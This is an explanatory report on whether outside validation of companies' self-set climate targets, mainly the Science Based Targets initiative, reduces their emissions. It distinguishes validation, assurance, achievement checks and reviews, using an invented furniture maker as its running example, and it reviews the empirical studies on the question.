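# Does outside verification of companies' self-set targets change what they do? Evidence from climate targets and its use for AI safety commitments

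## What does it mean to validate a target that a company set itself?

A self-set target is a goal or rule that a company chooses to adopt and whose content it largely decides. For example, a supermarket chain may promise to halve its emissions by 2030, or an AI developer may publish a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Usually nobody outside the company can force it to keep such a promise, and outsiders struggle to tell a serious promise from an empty one. Companies therefore often turn to a verifier, an outside body that checks the target, the data behind it or the company's conduct.

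Climate targets are useful for studying such checks because thousands of companies have put theirs through the same procedure. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity that developed with support from the World Resources Institute, WWF, the UN Global Compact and others, writes standards for corporate emissions targets and checks whether companies' targets meet them. Using SBTi's data, Japan's Ministry of the Environment counted 642 companies with validated targets in March 2021 and 10,494 in March 2026 (*SBT参加企業*, 2026). SBTi now gives the number as more than 11,000 in *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

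"Validated" describes a company's target on the day SBTi approved it, not how the company behaves. Checking anything else is a separate exercise, and if anyone does it, it is someone other than SBTi.

### Five checks and one furniture maker

| Check | What the verifier asks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the target meet a published standard of ambition? | When the company sets the target |
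| Assurance | Are the data that the company reports, such as its emissions, accurate? | When the company reports |
| Achievement check | Did the company meet the target? | At the end of the target period |
| Compliance review | Does the company follow its own stated rules? | While the rules are in force |
| Adequacy review | Would the rules be good enough if the company followed them? | Before or while the rules are in force |

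Aldern, an invented furniture maker, emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 from its boilers, its lorries and the electricity it bought. In 2021 it promises to cut this to 58,000 tonnes by 2030. SBTi compares the target with its standard and validates it before Aldern has cut any emissions.

In 2025 Aldern hires an auditor to check its reported emissions. The auditor finds that the company left out a drying plant that it opened in 2023 and that emits 8,000 tonnes a year. Aldern therefore fails assurance, although its target is as ambitious as before. The company corrects its books and keeps them properly from then on. In 2030 the auditor confirms the new total of 70,000 tonnes, so Aldern passes assurance, but it fails the achievement check by 12,000 tonnes. The auditor confirms only that the total is accurate and does not judge whether it is low enough.

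Aldern also had a rule for meeting its target. Before buying a boiler, its staff had to add a charge of €20 for every tonne the boiler would emit, and then pick the cheapest option. A reviewer checks the purchasing files and finds that they did this every time, so Aldern passes the compliance review. But at €20 a tonne the gas boiler was always the cheapest, so a second reviewer, who asks whether the rule could have delivered the cut, fails it on adequacy.

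A company can also have an excellent rule that nobody follows. And if furniture sales had slumped, Aldern's emissions might have fallen to 58,000 tonnes with the useless rule still in place, and the company would then have met its target without doing much to reduce emissions. None of these checks can replace another, and a company that has passed one has an incentive not to draw attention to which one it passed.

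### From commitment to submission

A company can start by publicly committing to obtain SBTi's validation within two years. Japan's Ministry of the Environment counted 2,362 companies at that stage in March 2026, down from 2,926 two years earlier. The fall could be good or bad news, because a company leaves the count either when its target is approved or when its commitment lapses.

The company then draws up an inventory of its emissions, sorted into three scopes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard on which SBTi builds. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls. For Aldern, these come from burning gas in its boilers and diesel in its lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from the sawmill that cuts the timber to the incinerator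 that burns the old sofa, and the Protocol divides them into fifteen categories. Most Scope 3 emissions are other companies' Scope 1 emissions, which is why Scope 3 is often the largest part of an inventory and the part a company knows least about.

A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the grid it draws on (the location-based method) or from the power contracts and certificates it has bought (the market-based method). Version 5.2 of SBTi's criteria for near-term targets (SBTi, 2024) let companies choose either method, provided they used the same one for the target and the progress reports. Under the market-based method, a company can lower its reported Scope 2 emissions by buying different contracts or certificates while still using the same amount of electricity from the same grid.

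Aldern sends the inventory and the proposed target to SBTi Services, a wholly owned subsidiary of SBTi, so the same organisation writes the standard and sells the review. The reviewers largely accept the inventory as submitted. SBTi (2026), in Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, states that neither it nor any validation body that it recognises "independently verifies the emissions data". The company and any auditor it hires remain responsible for the numbers. In its 2021 rules, *Net Zero Standard Criteria V1.0*, SBTi reserved the right to withdraw a validation if the company had supplied incorrect information that affected the result, though this depends on someone discovering the error.

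### Which emissions the target must cover

The reviewers first check coverage. Under SBTi's 2024 criteria, the target had to cover Scope 1 and 2 emissions for the whole company, including subsidiaries, though the company could leave out up to 5% of the two scopes combined. Carbon credits, which a company buys to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, did not count as progress toward the target.

A company had to set a target for Scope 3 if it made up 40% or more of the company's total emissions, and the target had to cover at least 67% of Scope 3. Suppose Aldern's Scope 3 emissions are 150,000 tonnes, which brings its total to 250,000. Scope 3 is then 60% of the total, so Aldern needs a target that covers at least 100,500 tonnes of it. With only 60,000 tonnes of Scope 3, the share would be 37.5%, and Aldern could leave its whole value chain out of its targets. Companies that sell or distribute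 fossil fuels had to set a target for the use of their products even if Scope 3 was below 40% of their total.

A company could "cover" these emissions without cutting them. It could satisfy the Scope 3 rule with an engagement target, for instance by getting suppliers to set their own targets. It could also promise to lower emissions per unit of product by 7% a year, though SBTi noted in the version history of its criteria that total emissions can rise under such a target. A growing company could therefore meet a validated Scope 3 target while its value chain emitted more every year.

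Version 2 replaces the thresholds with company categories. Companies in Category A must set a Scope 3 target, whatever share of their emissions Scope 3 makes up. This category covers any company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees. In high-income countries, it also covers many medium-sized companies, including any with Scope 1 and 2 emissions of at least 10,000 tonnes. The target is optional for the smaller companies in Category B. A Scope 3 target must cover every emissions category that makes up at least 5% of the company's Scope 3 emissions, with some permitted exclusions, such as employees' commuting.

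This rule will usually be stricter for a company like Aldern, but not always. If eight categories each made up 4.9% of its Scope 3 emissions, the company could leave out 39%, more than the 33% the old rule allowed. This example doesn't show how common such inventories are. Version 2 also drops the 7% method, on the grounds that no scientific pathway supported it.

### How steep the cut must be

For Scopes 1 and 2 the basic method is absolute contraction. The company cuts its total emissions by the same number of tonnes every year, and that number is a fixed percentage of what it emitted in the base year:

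emissions after *t* years = base-year emissions × (1 − *r* × *t*)

where *r* is the annual rate. Microsoft, in a guide that summarises Version 5 of SBTi's criteria, gives the minimum rate as 4.2% and the target date as five to ten years after submission. With 100,000 tonnes in 2020, Aldern must cut 4,200 tonnes a year. That takes it to 95,800 tonnes in 2021, to 79,000 in 2025 and to 58,000 in 2030, a cut of 42%. The base matters. If the company cut 4.2% of the *previous* year's emissions each time, it would still be emitting about 65,100 tonnes in 2030.

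The 4.2% rate still applies in Version 1.3.1, the standard in force in late 2026, but only as a minimum. In April 2026 SBTi changed the calculation so that the required rate depends on the number of years between a company's base year and the year it is due to reach net zero. Net zero means cutting emissions to a small remainder and removing an equal amount of carbon from the air.

This change can halve the cut a company must make by 2030. *Navigating the SBTi's Revised Minimum Ambition*, by the consultancy Anthesis, quotes SBTi's account of the old method, under which a company with a 2025 base year had to cut 8.4% a year and one with a 2026 base year 10.5%. Both rates add up to 42% by 2030, so these companies had to make the same percentage cut as those that had started in 2020, in half the time or less. According to Trellis, a trade publication on corporate sustainability, consultants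 put the new requirement for a 2025 base year at 21% for some companies. A straight line from 2025 to zero in 2050 falls by 4% of the base a year. The floor raises this to 4.2%, which over five years gives the consultants' figure of 21%.

So a competitor of Aldern's that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025 can now get approval for a target of 79,000 tonnes in 2030, while Aldern's target for that year is 58,000. Both targets would be validated. The argument for the change is that the old rates had become so steep that companies would have stayed away, and a 21% target that a company accepts may do more than a 42% target that it never sets. This is plausible, but it holds only if targets change what companies do. If they merely record what companies were planning anyway, SBTi has relaxed its standard and added companies to its list without reducing emissions.

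### After approval

After approving a target, SBTi publishes it on its online dashboard, and the company reports its emissions and progress every year. Companies set nearly all existing targets under rules that also required them to review each target at least every five years and, if necessary, update it to meet newer criteria. This revalidation again assessed the target, so a company whose emissions had risen could pass by setting a sufficiently ambitious new one.

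The procedure lacked two things that an outsider might expect. The first was a check on how the company would reach its target. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), which lists the differences between the old standard and the new, records that Version 1 had no explicit criteria on board accountability or on a transition plan, the document in which a company sets out the steps it will take. SBTi did not ask Aldern which boilers it would replace, when it would replace them, or with what money.

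The other is the result, meaning whether companies met their targets. *SBTi 2.0*, from the German trade publisher Haufe, reports a complaint by climate scientists and campaigners that hardly anyone checked this under Version 1. It adds that the base-year inventory needed no external check either. In the terms used above, SBTi carried out validation but not assurance, the achievement check or either kind of review. Some companies had their emissions data assured anyway, by choice or because a regulator required it, but SBTi's approval did not depend on it.

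S&P Global notes that the targets of the 11,000 or so companies were validated under the first version and stay valid until the end of their five-year cycle. So far, researchers have therefore only been able to observe the effect of checking once, at the start, whether a target meets a standard of ambition. Even if that effect turned out to be small, checking whether companies achieved their targets might still have a larger one.

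### What Version 2 changes

SBTi published Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 February 2027 according to the standard (31 January according to the list of changes), and companies may use the old rules until 31 January 2028. In late 2026, the text is final but no company yet has a target validated under it. Watson (2026), SBTi's head of corporate standards, describes SBTi in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* as moving from validating ambition to recognising the progress that companies report.

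Assurance becomes compulsory for Category A companies. An accredited third party must check the base-year inventory for all three scopes and the other figures used to set the target. The minimum is limited assurance, the lighter of the two usual grades, in which the auditor does fewer tests and concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the figures are materially wrong. A second check follows at the end of the five-year target period. In the years between, companies must report whether their data was assured, but SBTi does not require assurance, and it only recommends a yearly Scope 3 inventory. An error like the one involving Aldern's drying plant in 2023 could therefore stay in the published figures for several years.

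At the end of the target period, the company goes through what SBTi calls the end-of-cycle assessment. The company calculates its progress on each target, a third party assures the data and calculations (again for Category A only), and a validation body then checks whether the company has done this as the standard requires. The process must finish within twelve months of the target date. This is much closer to an achievement check than anything in Version 1, but it falls short of one because little so far depends on the result. Companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", and one that misses can remain in the scheme if it explains what stood in its way and sets a new target. SBTi intends to require a minimum amount of progress from companies that return for a second cycle. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on the amount, which SBTi has left to an assurance manual.

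For now, the main consequence of missing a target is having to cut emissions faster afterwards. Suppose Aldern were under Version 2 and ended the cycle at 70,000 tonnes instead of 58,000. Its next target would start from 70,000 tonnes. On a straight line to zero in 2050 (ignoring the small remainder that SBTi allows), it would have to cut 3,500 tonnes a year, against 2,900 if it had met its target. Its target for 2035 would be 52,500 tonnes, against 43,500. Aldern would have to catch up, but it could take twenty years to do so, and it would not have to make up for the extra tonnes it emitted along the way.

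The new rules also make "progress" harder to interpret. Where a company cannot act directly, it may support emissions cuts elsewhere in its sector or in a shared system such as the gas grid, often by buying certificates, and report this as part of carrying out its target. SBTi requires the company to report such actions separately from its physical inventory and allows it to claim an emissions reduction only for changes in the inventory. Readers of a company's report in 2032 will need to know whether "progress" refers to these actions or to changes in the inventory.

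Every company must now have a board-approved transition plan, and the larger ones must publish theirs. SBTi confirms that the plan exists and contains the required parts, including actions, dates, assumptions and dependencies, but it states that it does not judge whether the plan is good or feasible. Aldern's plan could include its €20 rule for boilers and still pass this check. Investors and campaigners can use the published plans to judge for themselves whether they are adequate.

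### A better target, better conduct, a better reputation

People who say that validation "works" may mean any of three results. The first is that a company sets a better target than it would otherwise have chosen. If Aldern's managers had first thought of a 25% cut and went to 42% because SBTi would have turned down anything less, validation improved the target, whatever Aldern did afterwards. The second is that Aldern emits less than it would have without validation. This is the result that matters for the climate, and it is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what Aldern would have emitted if it had never applied. The third is that customers, investors and regulators think better of Aldern, whether or not its emissions change.

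People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. SBTi cites a survey of companies with validated targets in which 95% noticed a good effect on their reputation, 80% said relations with investors had improved, and 86% reported a positive effect on the pace of their emissions cuts. The first two figures are believable, since companies are fairly well placed to know how customers and investors treat them. The 86% deserves much less weight because the companies were judging their own decision, and the survey as SBTi presents it includes no comparison with companies that had no target. A company that had been planning to cut its emissions anyway could honestly have reported a positive effect.

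How reputation relates to the other two results depends partly on how much people can learn from the label. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026), an independent critique, warns that Version 2 gives companies so much flexibility that its validations may not distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. If so, Aldern and a much less ambitious competitor will get the same credit from customers, and neither will get more for exceeding the minimum. Companies also get this credit when SBTi approves the target, before emissions have fallen. That may push a company to keep its promise, because it now has a reputation to lose, or it may remove the outside pressure that would have made the company act.

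## Do firms with validated climate targets cut emissions more than they would have anyway?

Companies with validated targets probably cut emissions somewhat more than they would have anyway, at least the emissions they control directly, but the evidence is thin. Although these companies tend to cut faster than others, it is hard to tell how much of that gap validation caused. Estimates range from no detectable effect on total emissions to a cut of about 10%. Most studies compare companies with and without validated targets, so their estimates combine the effect of having a target with the effect of SBTi's check on it.

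### Twelve points or four

*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) cites SBTi's 2021 progress report, which estimated that companies with approved targets cut their emissions by 12% in 2020. But emissions in the economies where those companies operated fell by an average of 10% that year, when the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft. Most of the 12% cut was therefore probably unrelated to the targets, and the remaining two percentage points may have been too.

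The reason is selection, meaning that firms that were going to improve anyway are more likely to sign up. A company that has just ordered electric boilers knows that its direct emissions will fall, so it can set a target and get credit for meeting it with little extra effort. A company with an old coal-fired kiln and no plan to replace it has good reason not to set one. Companies with targets would then outperform the others even if SBTi's approval had no effect.

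SBTi has also reviewed the evidence, drawing on a survey of 171 firms and on 22 studies. It has a financial interest in the answer, since its subsidiary sells the validations. The number of studies matters less than how each one dealt with selection, because if all 22 had only compared firms that volunteered with firms that didn't, they would all have the same bias.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions at firms that adopt a target with the change at similar firms that do not. Suppose a group of companies adopts validated targets, and its emissions fall from 100 to 88 over the next few years. Researchers match it with a second group that is similar in things like size, profits and past emissions but did not adopt a target, and that group's emissions fall from 100 to 92.

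effect = (88 − 100) − (92 − 100) = −12 + 8 = −4

Adopters cut their emissions by 12 points, and the estimated effect of adoption is 4 of those points. They would apparently have cut the other 8 anyway because of cleaner grids, better machines or a weak economy.

This comparison works only if the adopters' emissions would have changed by the same amount as the matched firms' emissions had the adopters not set targets. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups may start from different levels, since only the changes count. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe what the adopters would have emitted without targets. Instead, they check whether the two groups' emissions changed by similar amounts before adoption.

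That check can miss selection bias when adopters had already planned to cut emissions. Suppose they had already ordered new boilers that would have taken them to 89 without a target. The true effect is then 1 point, but the calculation still gives 4. Emissions trends before adoption still look parallel because the boilers had not arrived yet.

The method can also understate the effect. If the matched firms would have fallen only to 95 but fell to 92 because they copied the adopters, the true effect is 7 points and the calculation again gives 4. The method can overstate the effect if an adopter cuts emissions by making fewer sofas while a matched rival makes more. It then counts the shift twice, as the adopter's fall and as the rival's rise, although total emissions have not changed.

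Companies also adopt targets in different years, which complicates the comparison. Older versions of the method sometimes compared late adopters with early ones. If the early adopters were still cutting emissions because of their targets, the late adopters' targets looked less effective than they were. Newer versions avoid this by comparing companies that have adopted a target only with companies that had not adopted one by then.

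### Which companies sign up

Selection is a problem here. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) covers 17,385 listed companies between 2011 and 2019. Of these, 455 had committed to SBTi or stated a target under it, and 1,957 had declared a target to CDP, a non-profit that asks companies to disclose their emissions and does not require their targets to match a 1.5°C pathway.

Companies with CDP targets emitted more than those without, but they were also larger. When Bolton and Kacperczyk compared companies in the same industry and controlled for size and other characteristics, the companies with targets emitted less. For SBTi, an increase of one standard deviation in direct emissions was associated with a 20% lower likelihood of committing. Using a different data set, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, also found that companies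 with higher emissions were less likely to adopt a validated target. Larger and more profitable companies with better environmental scores were more likely to adopt one.

Researchers can match on differences like these, but the timing of commitments is harder to handle. Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each company with itself over the years and found that it was less likely to commit when its emissions had gone up. Companies therefore tend to commit after their emissions have fallen. If emissions would have kept falling anyway, difference-in-differences may attribute the further decline to the target. If the fall was temporary, for example because a factory closed for repairs, emissions will rise again and the target will look less effective than it was.

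Sun and colleagues cite two earlier studies which suggest that companies with validated targets were already making progress. Freiberg and colleagues found in 2021 that companies with a record of setting and achieving ambitious targets were more likely to adopt validated ones. Giesekam and colleagues, also in 2021, found that companies had achieved many validated targets within the year of approval, and asked whether these had "inspired rapid action or rewarded historical achievement". For targets achieved that quickly, historical achievement seems the more likely explanation, since few companies can replace equipment such as boilers within months.

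Selection also limits how much the scheme can help the climate, even if it works on the companies that join. If validation cut emissions by 9% at companies that together produced a tenth of all corporate emissions, total corporate emissions would fall by 0.9%. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies reduced their emissions after committing, but the effect on the emissions of all listed companies was small. The 2025 journal version of *Firm Commitments* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the campaigns met most resistance from the companies that most needed to cut.

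### Total emissions

Sun and colleagues tested the effect on total emissions most directly. They started with 4,163 listed non-financial companies that disclosed their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. They used each company's revenue, workforce, profit margin, environmental score and emissions to estimate how likely it was to adopt a validated target. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter with the closest likelihood in the year before adoption. This left 377 pairs of companies, with data from 2011 to 2021.

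The simplest model gave a coefficient of −0.103. The model uses the logarithm of emissions, so this corresponds to a cut of about 9.8% relative to the matched companies. The result was statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than one time in twenty if targets had no effect. With controls for changes in revenue, workforce, profit margin and environmental score, the estimated cut shrank to about 8.5% (a coefficient of −0.089) and was no longer significant.

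That last step means less than it may seem to, because both estimates are very close to the threshold for statistical significance, one just inside it and the other just outside. The second is compatible with anything from roughly no effect to a cut of about 16%. Sun and colleagues also repeated the analysis with stricter matching, which sorts companies into bins and compares only those in the same bin. That left 172 adopters and gave a significant cut of about 9.3%. The two methods therefore give similar estimates of the effect, but neither estimate is precise. In the main sample, however, Sun and colleagues found no significant effect on emissions per unit of revenue or on yearly percentage changes in emissions.

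They also split the effect by the number of years since adoption:

| Years since adoption | Cut relative to matched companies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |

Only the year-five figure is statistically significant, and it rests on six companies that adopted targets in 2016. Most adopters joined in 2020 or 2021 and appear only in the first rows, so the rows do not describe the same companies. We would expect the effect to grow if targets lead companies to replace equipment, which takes years, but the 52% may reflect those six companies more than what the others can expect by their fifth year.

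The matching also has a weakness. The typical non-adopter emitted less than the typical adopter before matching, but about 35% more afterwards. Sun and colleagues compare each company with its own average, which removes any constant gap in emissions but does not help if larger emitters also change at a different pace. They found no significant difference in trends before adoption, which is reassuring but, as the boiler example shows, not conclusive.

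They also found that companies whose emissions were in the lowest fifth or quarter of their industry cut more after adoption than the rest, while the highest emitters showed no similar extra reduction. The difference was not significant in the main sample under narrower definitions of the cleanest companies, so it may not hold up. If it does, validated targets have the least effect on the companies with the most emissions to cut.

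### Emissions per unit of revenue

Coqueret and colleagues tried to address selection differently, using data on more than 22,000 listed companies from 2014 to 2023. Besides matching, they looked for an outside influence that made some companies more likely to adopt a target for reasons unrelated to their own plans. They chose a reporting system for cities and regions, which CDP and ICLEI, a network of local governments, launched in 2018 and extended country by country. They reasoned that when local governments start reporting in public, companies in the same country come under more pressure to make climate commitments.

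The system raised the share of companies with SBTi targets by only 3.7 percentage points. It was also associated with an extra fall of 0.047 percentage points a year in emissions intensity (tonnes emitted per million of revenue) across all companies in the participating countries. Coqueret and colleagues attribute all of this fall to the few companies that adopted a target because of the system. Dividing 0.047 by 0.037 gives their headline result, an extra fall of about 1.26% a year for those companies, or roughly 6% over five years.

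The result is fragile because the division is valid only if the reporting system affected companies' emissions solely through SBTi targets. A company could respond to pressure from the system by insulating its factory without contacting SBTi. If just 0.02 of the 0.047 points came from such responses, the estimate would drop from 1.26% to about 0.7%. Coqueret and colleagues checked that the system's spread was unrelated to the strictness of countries' environmental policy, which rules out one rival explanation. However, nearly nine in ten of the affected companies are in the 42 countries that joined in the first year, so anything else that changed in those countries from 2018 onwards could also affect the result.

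For total emissions, the same method gave an effect of almost exactly zero, ranging from a cut of 0.41% a year to a rise of 0.44%. An alternative version of the calculation gave a cut of 0.81% a year, which was not significant either. Coqueret and colleagues suggest that companies start with efficiency and that cuts in total emissions may come later. That could be right, but emissions intensity is emissions divided by revenue, so it also falls when revenue rises. Suppose Aldern, the furniture maker, emits 100,000 tonnes on revenue of €500 million. If it raises its prices and earns €506.4 million from the same sofas, its emissions intensity falls by 1.26% while its total emissions stay the same.

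Emissions intensity can fall much faster than total emissions. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2023 the average company in its sample lowered its emissions intensity by about 25% but its total emissions by only about 7%. A finding that validated targets lowered intensity, with no matching effect on totals, is therefore weak evidence that they reduced emissions, even if the effect on intensity is real.

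### Cuts in the boiler room and cuts on paper

Schüder and colleagues (2026) analysed each emissions scope separately. They matched companies using the binning method from Sun and colleagues' second test, which left 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia. They followed participants for up to four years after they joined SBTi. They found improvements in Scope 1 and in market-based Scope 2, which counts purchased certificates, but no measurable effect on location-based Scope 2, which excludes them, or on Scope 3.

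The split within Scope 2 matters because of renewable energy certificates. A certificate records that a generator fed one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity into the grid, and the generator can sell it separately from the electricity. Suppose 20,000 of Aldern's 100,000 tonnes come from using 50,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Aldern buys 50,000 certificates from a wind farm that has been running since 2012. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions drop to zero, which counts as almost half of the 42,000-tonne cut its target requires. But its saws use as much electricity as before, from the same turbines and gas plants. If every customer's emissions were counted consistently, the 20,000 tonnes would move to those who had not bought certificates.

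Bjørn and colleagues raised this objection to science-based targets in 2022. The defence is that certificates and power contracts can lead to physical cuts if they pay for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built. A long-term contract that helps a developer borrow money may well do this, but a certificate from an old wind farm almost certainly doesn't. The location-based method would miss the benefit of a new wind farm, because the farm makes the grid cleaner for every customer, including the matched companies. So the result for location-based Scope 2 does not prove that the purchases achieved nothing.

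It does suggest that companies with targets did not use much less electricity than the others. But a company that replaces gas boilers with electric ones lowers its Scope 1 emissions and raises its location-based Scope 2 emissions, and that increase could hide electricity savings elsewhere in the factory.

The improvement in Scope 1 is the most encouraging result in this literature, because a company cannot lower its Scope 1 emissions by buying certificates. It can still move them to another category, however. If Aldern sells its lorries and hires a haulier, the diesel emissions move from Scope 1 to Scope 3. Researchers would have trouble detecting this because Scope 3 data are so poor. In the data that Coqueret and colleagues used, 96% of the Scope 3 figures were model estimates. Sun and colleagues left Scope 3 out altogether, partly because a rise may only mean that a company has found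 a source it had overlooked. The absence of a measurable effect on Scope 3 may therefore mean either that emissions did not change or that the data were too poor to show a change.

### Targets that nobody validated

These studies don't isolate the effect of validation, because the companies without validated targets may have had targets of their own, or none. To measure that effect, one would want to compare companies with equally ambitious targets, only some of which SBTi had validated.

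Freiberg and colleagues came closer than most to isolating the effect of validation, because they studied only companies that already had carbon targets. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the companies that adopted validated targets set themselves harder goals, invested more in carbon projects, and reported larger emissions cuts and savings from those projects. This is decent evidence that validation goes with better targets, and the investment suggests that the companies did more than announce them. But a company can report savings from its projects without its total emissions falling, and Coqueret and colleagues point out that the study did not identify the effect of adoption on actual emissions.

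Unvalidated promises sometimes precede cuts too. *Corporate Green Pledges* (Bauer, Huber and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find companies' emissions pledges in news articles. About 8% of listed American companies had made one, and these companies later reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk found a larger fall in emissions after commitments made through CDP than after those made through SBTi. Their SBTi group included companies that had promised to set a target but had not yet had one approved, so this was not a fair test of validation. Still, one would not expect a larger fall in the CDP group if the check on ambition were the main cause of the cuts.

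Dietz and Hastreiter studied net zero targets, whether or not SBTi had validated them. Among 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors, the number with such a target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They matched adopters with similar companies that had not yet adopted a target, which gave them a sample of 906. After adoption, adopters' emissions tended to fall relative to those of the matched companies, especially in the second and third years, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

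They also examined how the companies were managed. Companies without targets caught up with the adopters on basic practices, such as giving a board member responsibility for climate policy. Demanding practices, such as charging an internal price for carbon, improved more among the adopters, but the improvement began the year before they announced their targets. Much of this early improvement came from companies that adopted targets in 2021. For these companies at least, the targets seem more to have announced a change already under way than to have caused it. An announcement can still be useful if it makes a change harder to reverse, but none of these studies ran long enough to show that.

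The results are more positive for validated targets than for net zero targets, where they are unclear, but this doesn't show that validation explains the difference. A promise for 2050 puts much less pressure on this year's budget than a target for 2030, and the studies differ in almost everything else as well.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Companies and years | Comparison group | Result |
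|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 754, 2011–2021 | Similar companies without a validated target | Total Scope 1 and 2 emissions about 9% lower, on the edge of significance |
| Coqueret and colleagues | More than 22,000 in the full data set, 2014–2023 | Companies in countries that the reporting system had not reached | Intensity falls by an extra 1.26% a year; no clear effect on total emissions |
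| Schüder and colleagues | 3,113, 2015–2024 | Similar companies that had not joined SBTi | Gains in Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 only |
| Dietz and Hastreiter | 906, 2015–2023 | Similar companies that had not yet set a net zero target | Lower emissions, but too imprecise to exclude no effect |

Several of these results could be true at once, because a company can lower its emissions intensity without lowering its total emissions, or lower its market-based Scope 2 emissions without changing its location-based ones.

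Sun and colleagues' data also stop in 2021, when most of their adopters had barely started and the pandemic was still distorting output. Their models control for the average effect of each year, but not for how differently the pandemic affected, say, an airline and a supermarket in 2020. Validated targets typically run for five to ten years, so few companies in any of these samples had reached their target year. The studies also describe mainly early adopters. The number of companies with validated targets grew about sixteenfold in the five years after March 2021, and Sun and colleagues suspect that many late adopters joined for marketing reasons or under pressure. If they are right, an estimate based on early adopters overstates the effect for most companies that have validated targets today.

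The comparison group also changes over time. As more large companies adopt targets, those without one become fewer and more unusual. They also face many of the same energy prices, regulations and customers as the adopters. If these pressures lead both groups to cut emissions, a researcher may find almost no difference between them. Some of the pressure could come from expectations that SBTi itself has created, and a comparison between companies would miss that effect.

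The most troubling difference is between companies that reported their own emissions and those whose emissions a data provider estimated throughout. Coqueret and colleagues found that SBTi approval went with much faster falls in total emissions in the first group, but found no such link in the second. They attribute this to a flaw in the providers' models, which estimate emissions largely from a company's past and its finances and could easily miss a change such as a new boiler. A less charitable explanation is that companies with a target to meet start calculating their emissions more favourably. The two groups contain different companies, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right, but Berg and colleagues found in 2024 that the cuts came mainly from companies that had also had their emissions data assured.

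## Is it the check on the target or the check on the data that matters?

Checking companies' emissions data makes their figures more accurate, and companies that have their data checked go on to report faster cuts than those that don't. Nobody has yet shown that the checking causes the cuts. The claim that checking the data matters more than SBTi's check on the target rests largely on one working paper, whose estimates are too imprecise to show which matters more.

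### Targets, auditors and later cuts

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, used data on 30,926 listed companies from 2016 to 2021, supplied by Clarity AI, a data provider where Oliver Huidobro works. Most of the figures were estimates for companies that had disclosed nothing, so for the main analysis Berg and colleagues kept only the 19,950 yearly Scope 1 emissions figures that companies had reported themselves. They then recorded which of these figures an outside body had assured and which companies had an SBTi target.

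Their models control for a company's industry, country, revenue, stock-market value, workforce and gross margin, and for the year. Gross margin matters because a company that makes its own parts has higher Scope 1 emissions than one that buys them. Companies with assured data reported 9.5% higher emissions intensity than comparable companies without assurance, and 13.7% higher total emissions. Over the following year, however, their emissions fell faster. The table gives the difference in that year's change between companies with a target or assurance and companies without:

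| | Target, ignoring assurance | Target, controlling for assurance | Assurance, controlling for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Scope 1 emissions | −5.1% | −3.4% (not significant) | −7.5% |
| Scope 1 emissions per unit of revenue | −1.1% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) | −3.3% |

When Berg and colleagues added assurance to the model, the estimate for targets shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that assurance seems to signal future cuts and that targets do not.

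Their evidence for the claim about targets is weak. The estimate of −3.4% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so it is compatible with effects from roughly zero to an extra cut of about 7% a year. For intensity, the range is from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 4%, which includes the 3.3% fall at companies with assurance.

The estimates for targets are imprecise because few companies in the data had a target that counted. Berg and colleagues counted only net zero targets and targets that promised a cut of more than 75%, so Aldern, with its validated target of 42%, would have been in the comparison group. Only 602 of the yearly figures came from companies with a qualifying target, and 454 of those were also assured, which leaves 148 for estimating what a target does without assurance. In their models of later cuts, Berg and colleagues also didn't test whether a target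 and assurance achieve more together than either does alone.

Part of the 7.5% fall in total emissions may have come from slower growth, because the smaller fall in intensity suggests that revenue also grew more slowly at companies with assurance. The paper dates from February 2024 and seems to have had no revision or published reply since.

### How closely auditors look

Berg and colleagues recorded only whether a company had assurance, not which of the two grades it had. For reasonable assurance, the auditor studies how the company compiles its figures, judges where errors are most likely, tests a sample of the data against evidence, and then states that the figures are materially correct. Limited assurance, the minimum under SBTi's Version 2, relies more on what managers tell the auditor and less on checking documents.

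Aldern's missing drying plant shows why the grade matters. An auditor giving limited assurance might ask for a list of factories and check the calculations for each one. If the plant isn't on the list, every calculation can be correct and the total can still be 8,000 tonnes too low. An auditor giving reasonable assurance is more likely to compare the list with Aldern's gas bills and find the missing plant.

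*Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) tested whether assurance makes companies' emissions figures more accurate. True emissions couldn't be observed, so the study estimated what each company should emit given its industry and output, and treated reported figures close to that estimate as more accurate. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention* (Gelfand, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that assurance improved accuracy by 26% for Scope 1 and 34% for Scope 2. The improvement was larger when the auditors were more thorough.

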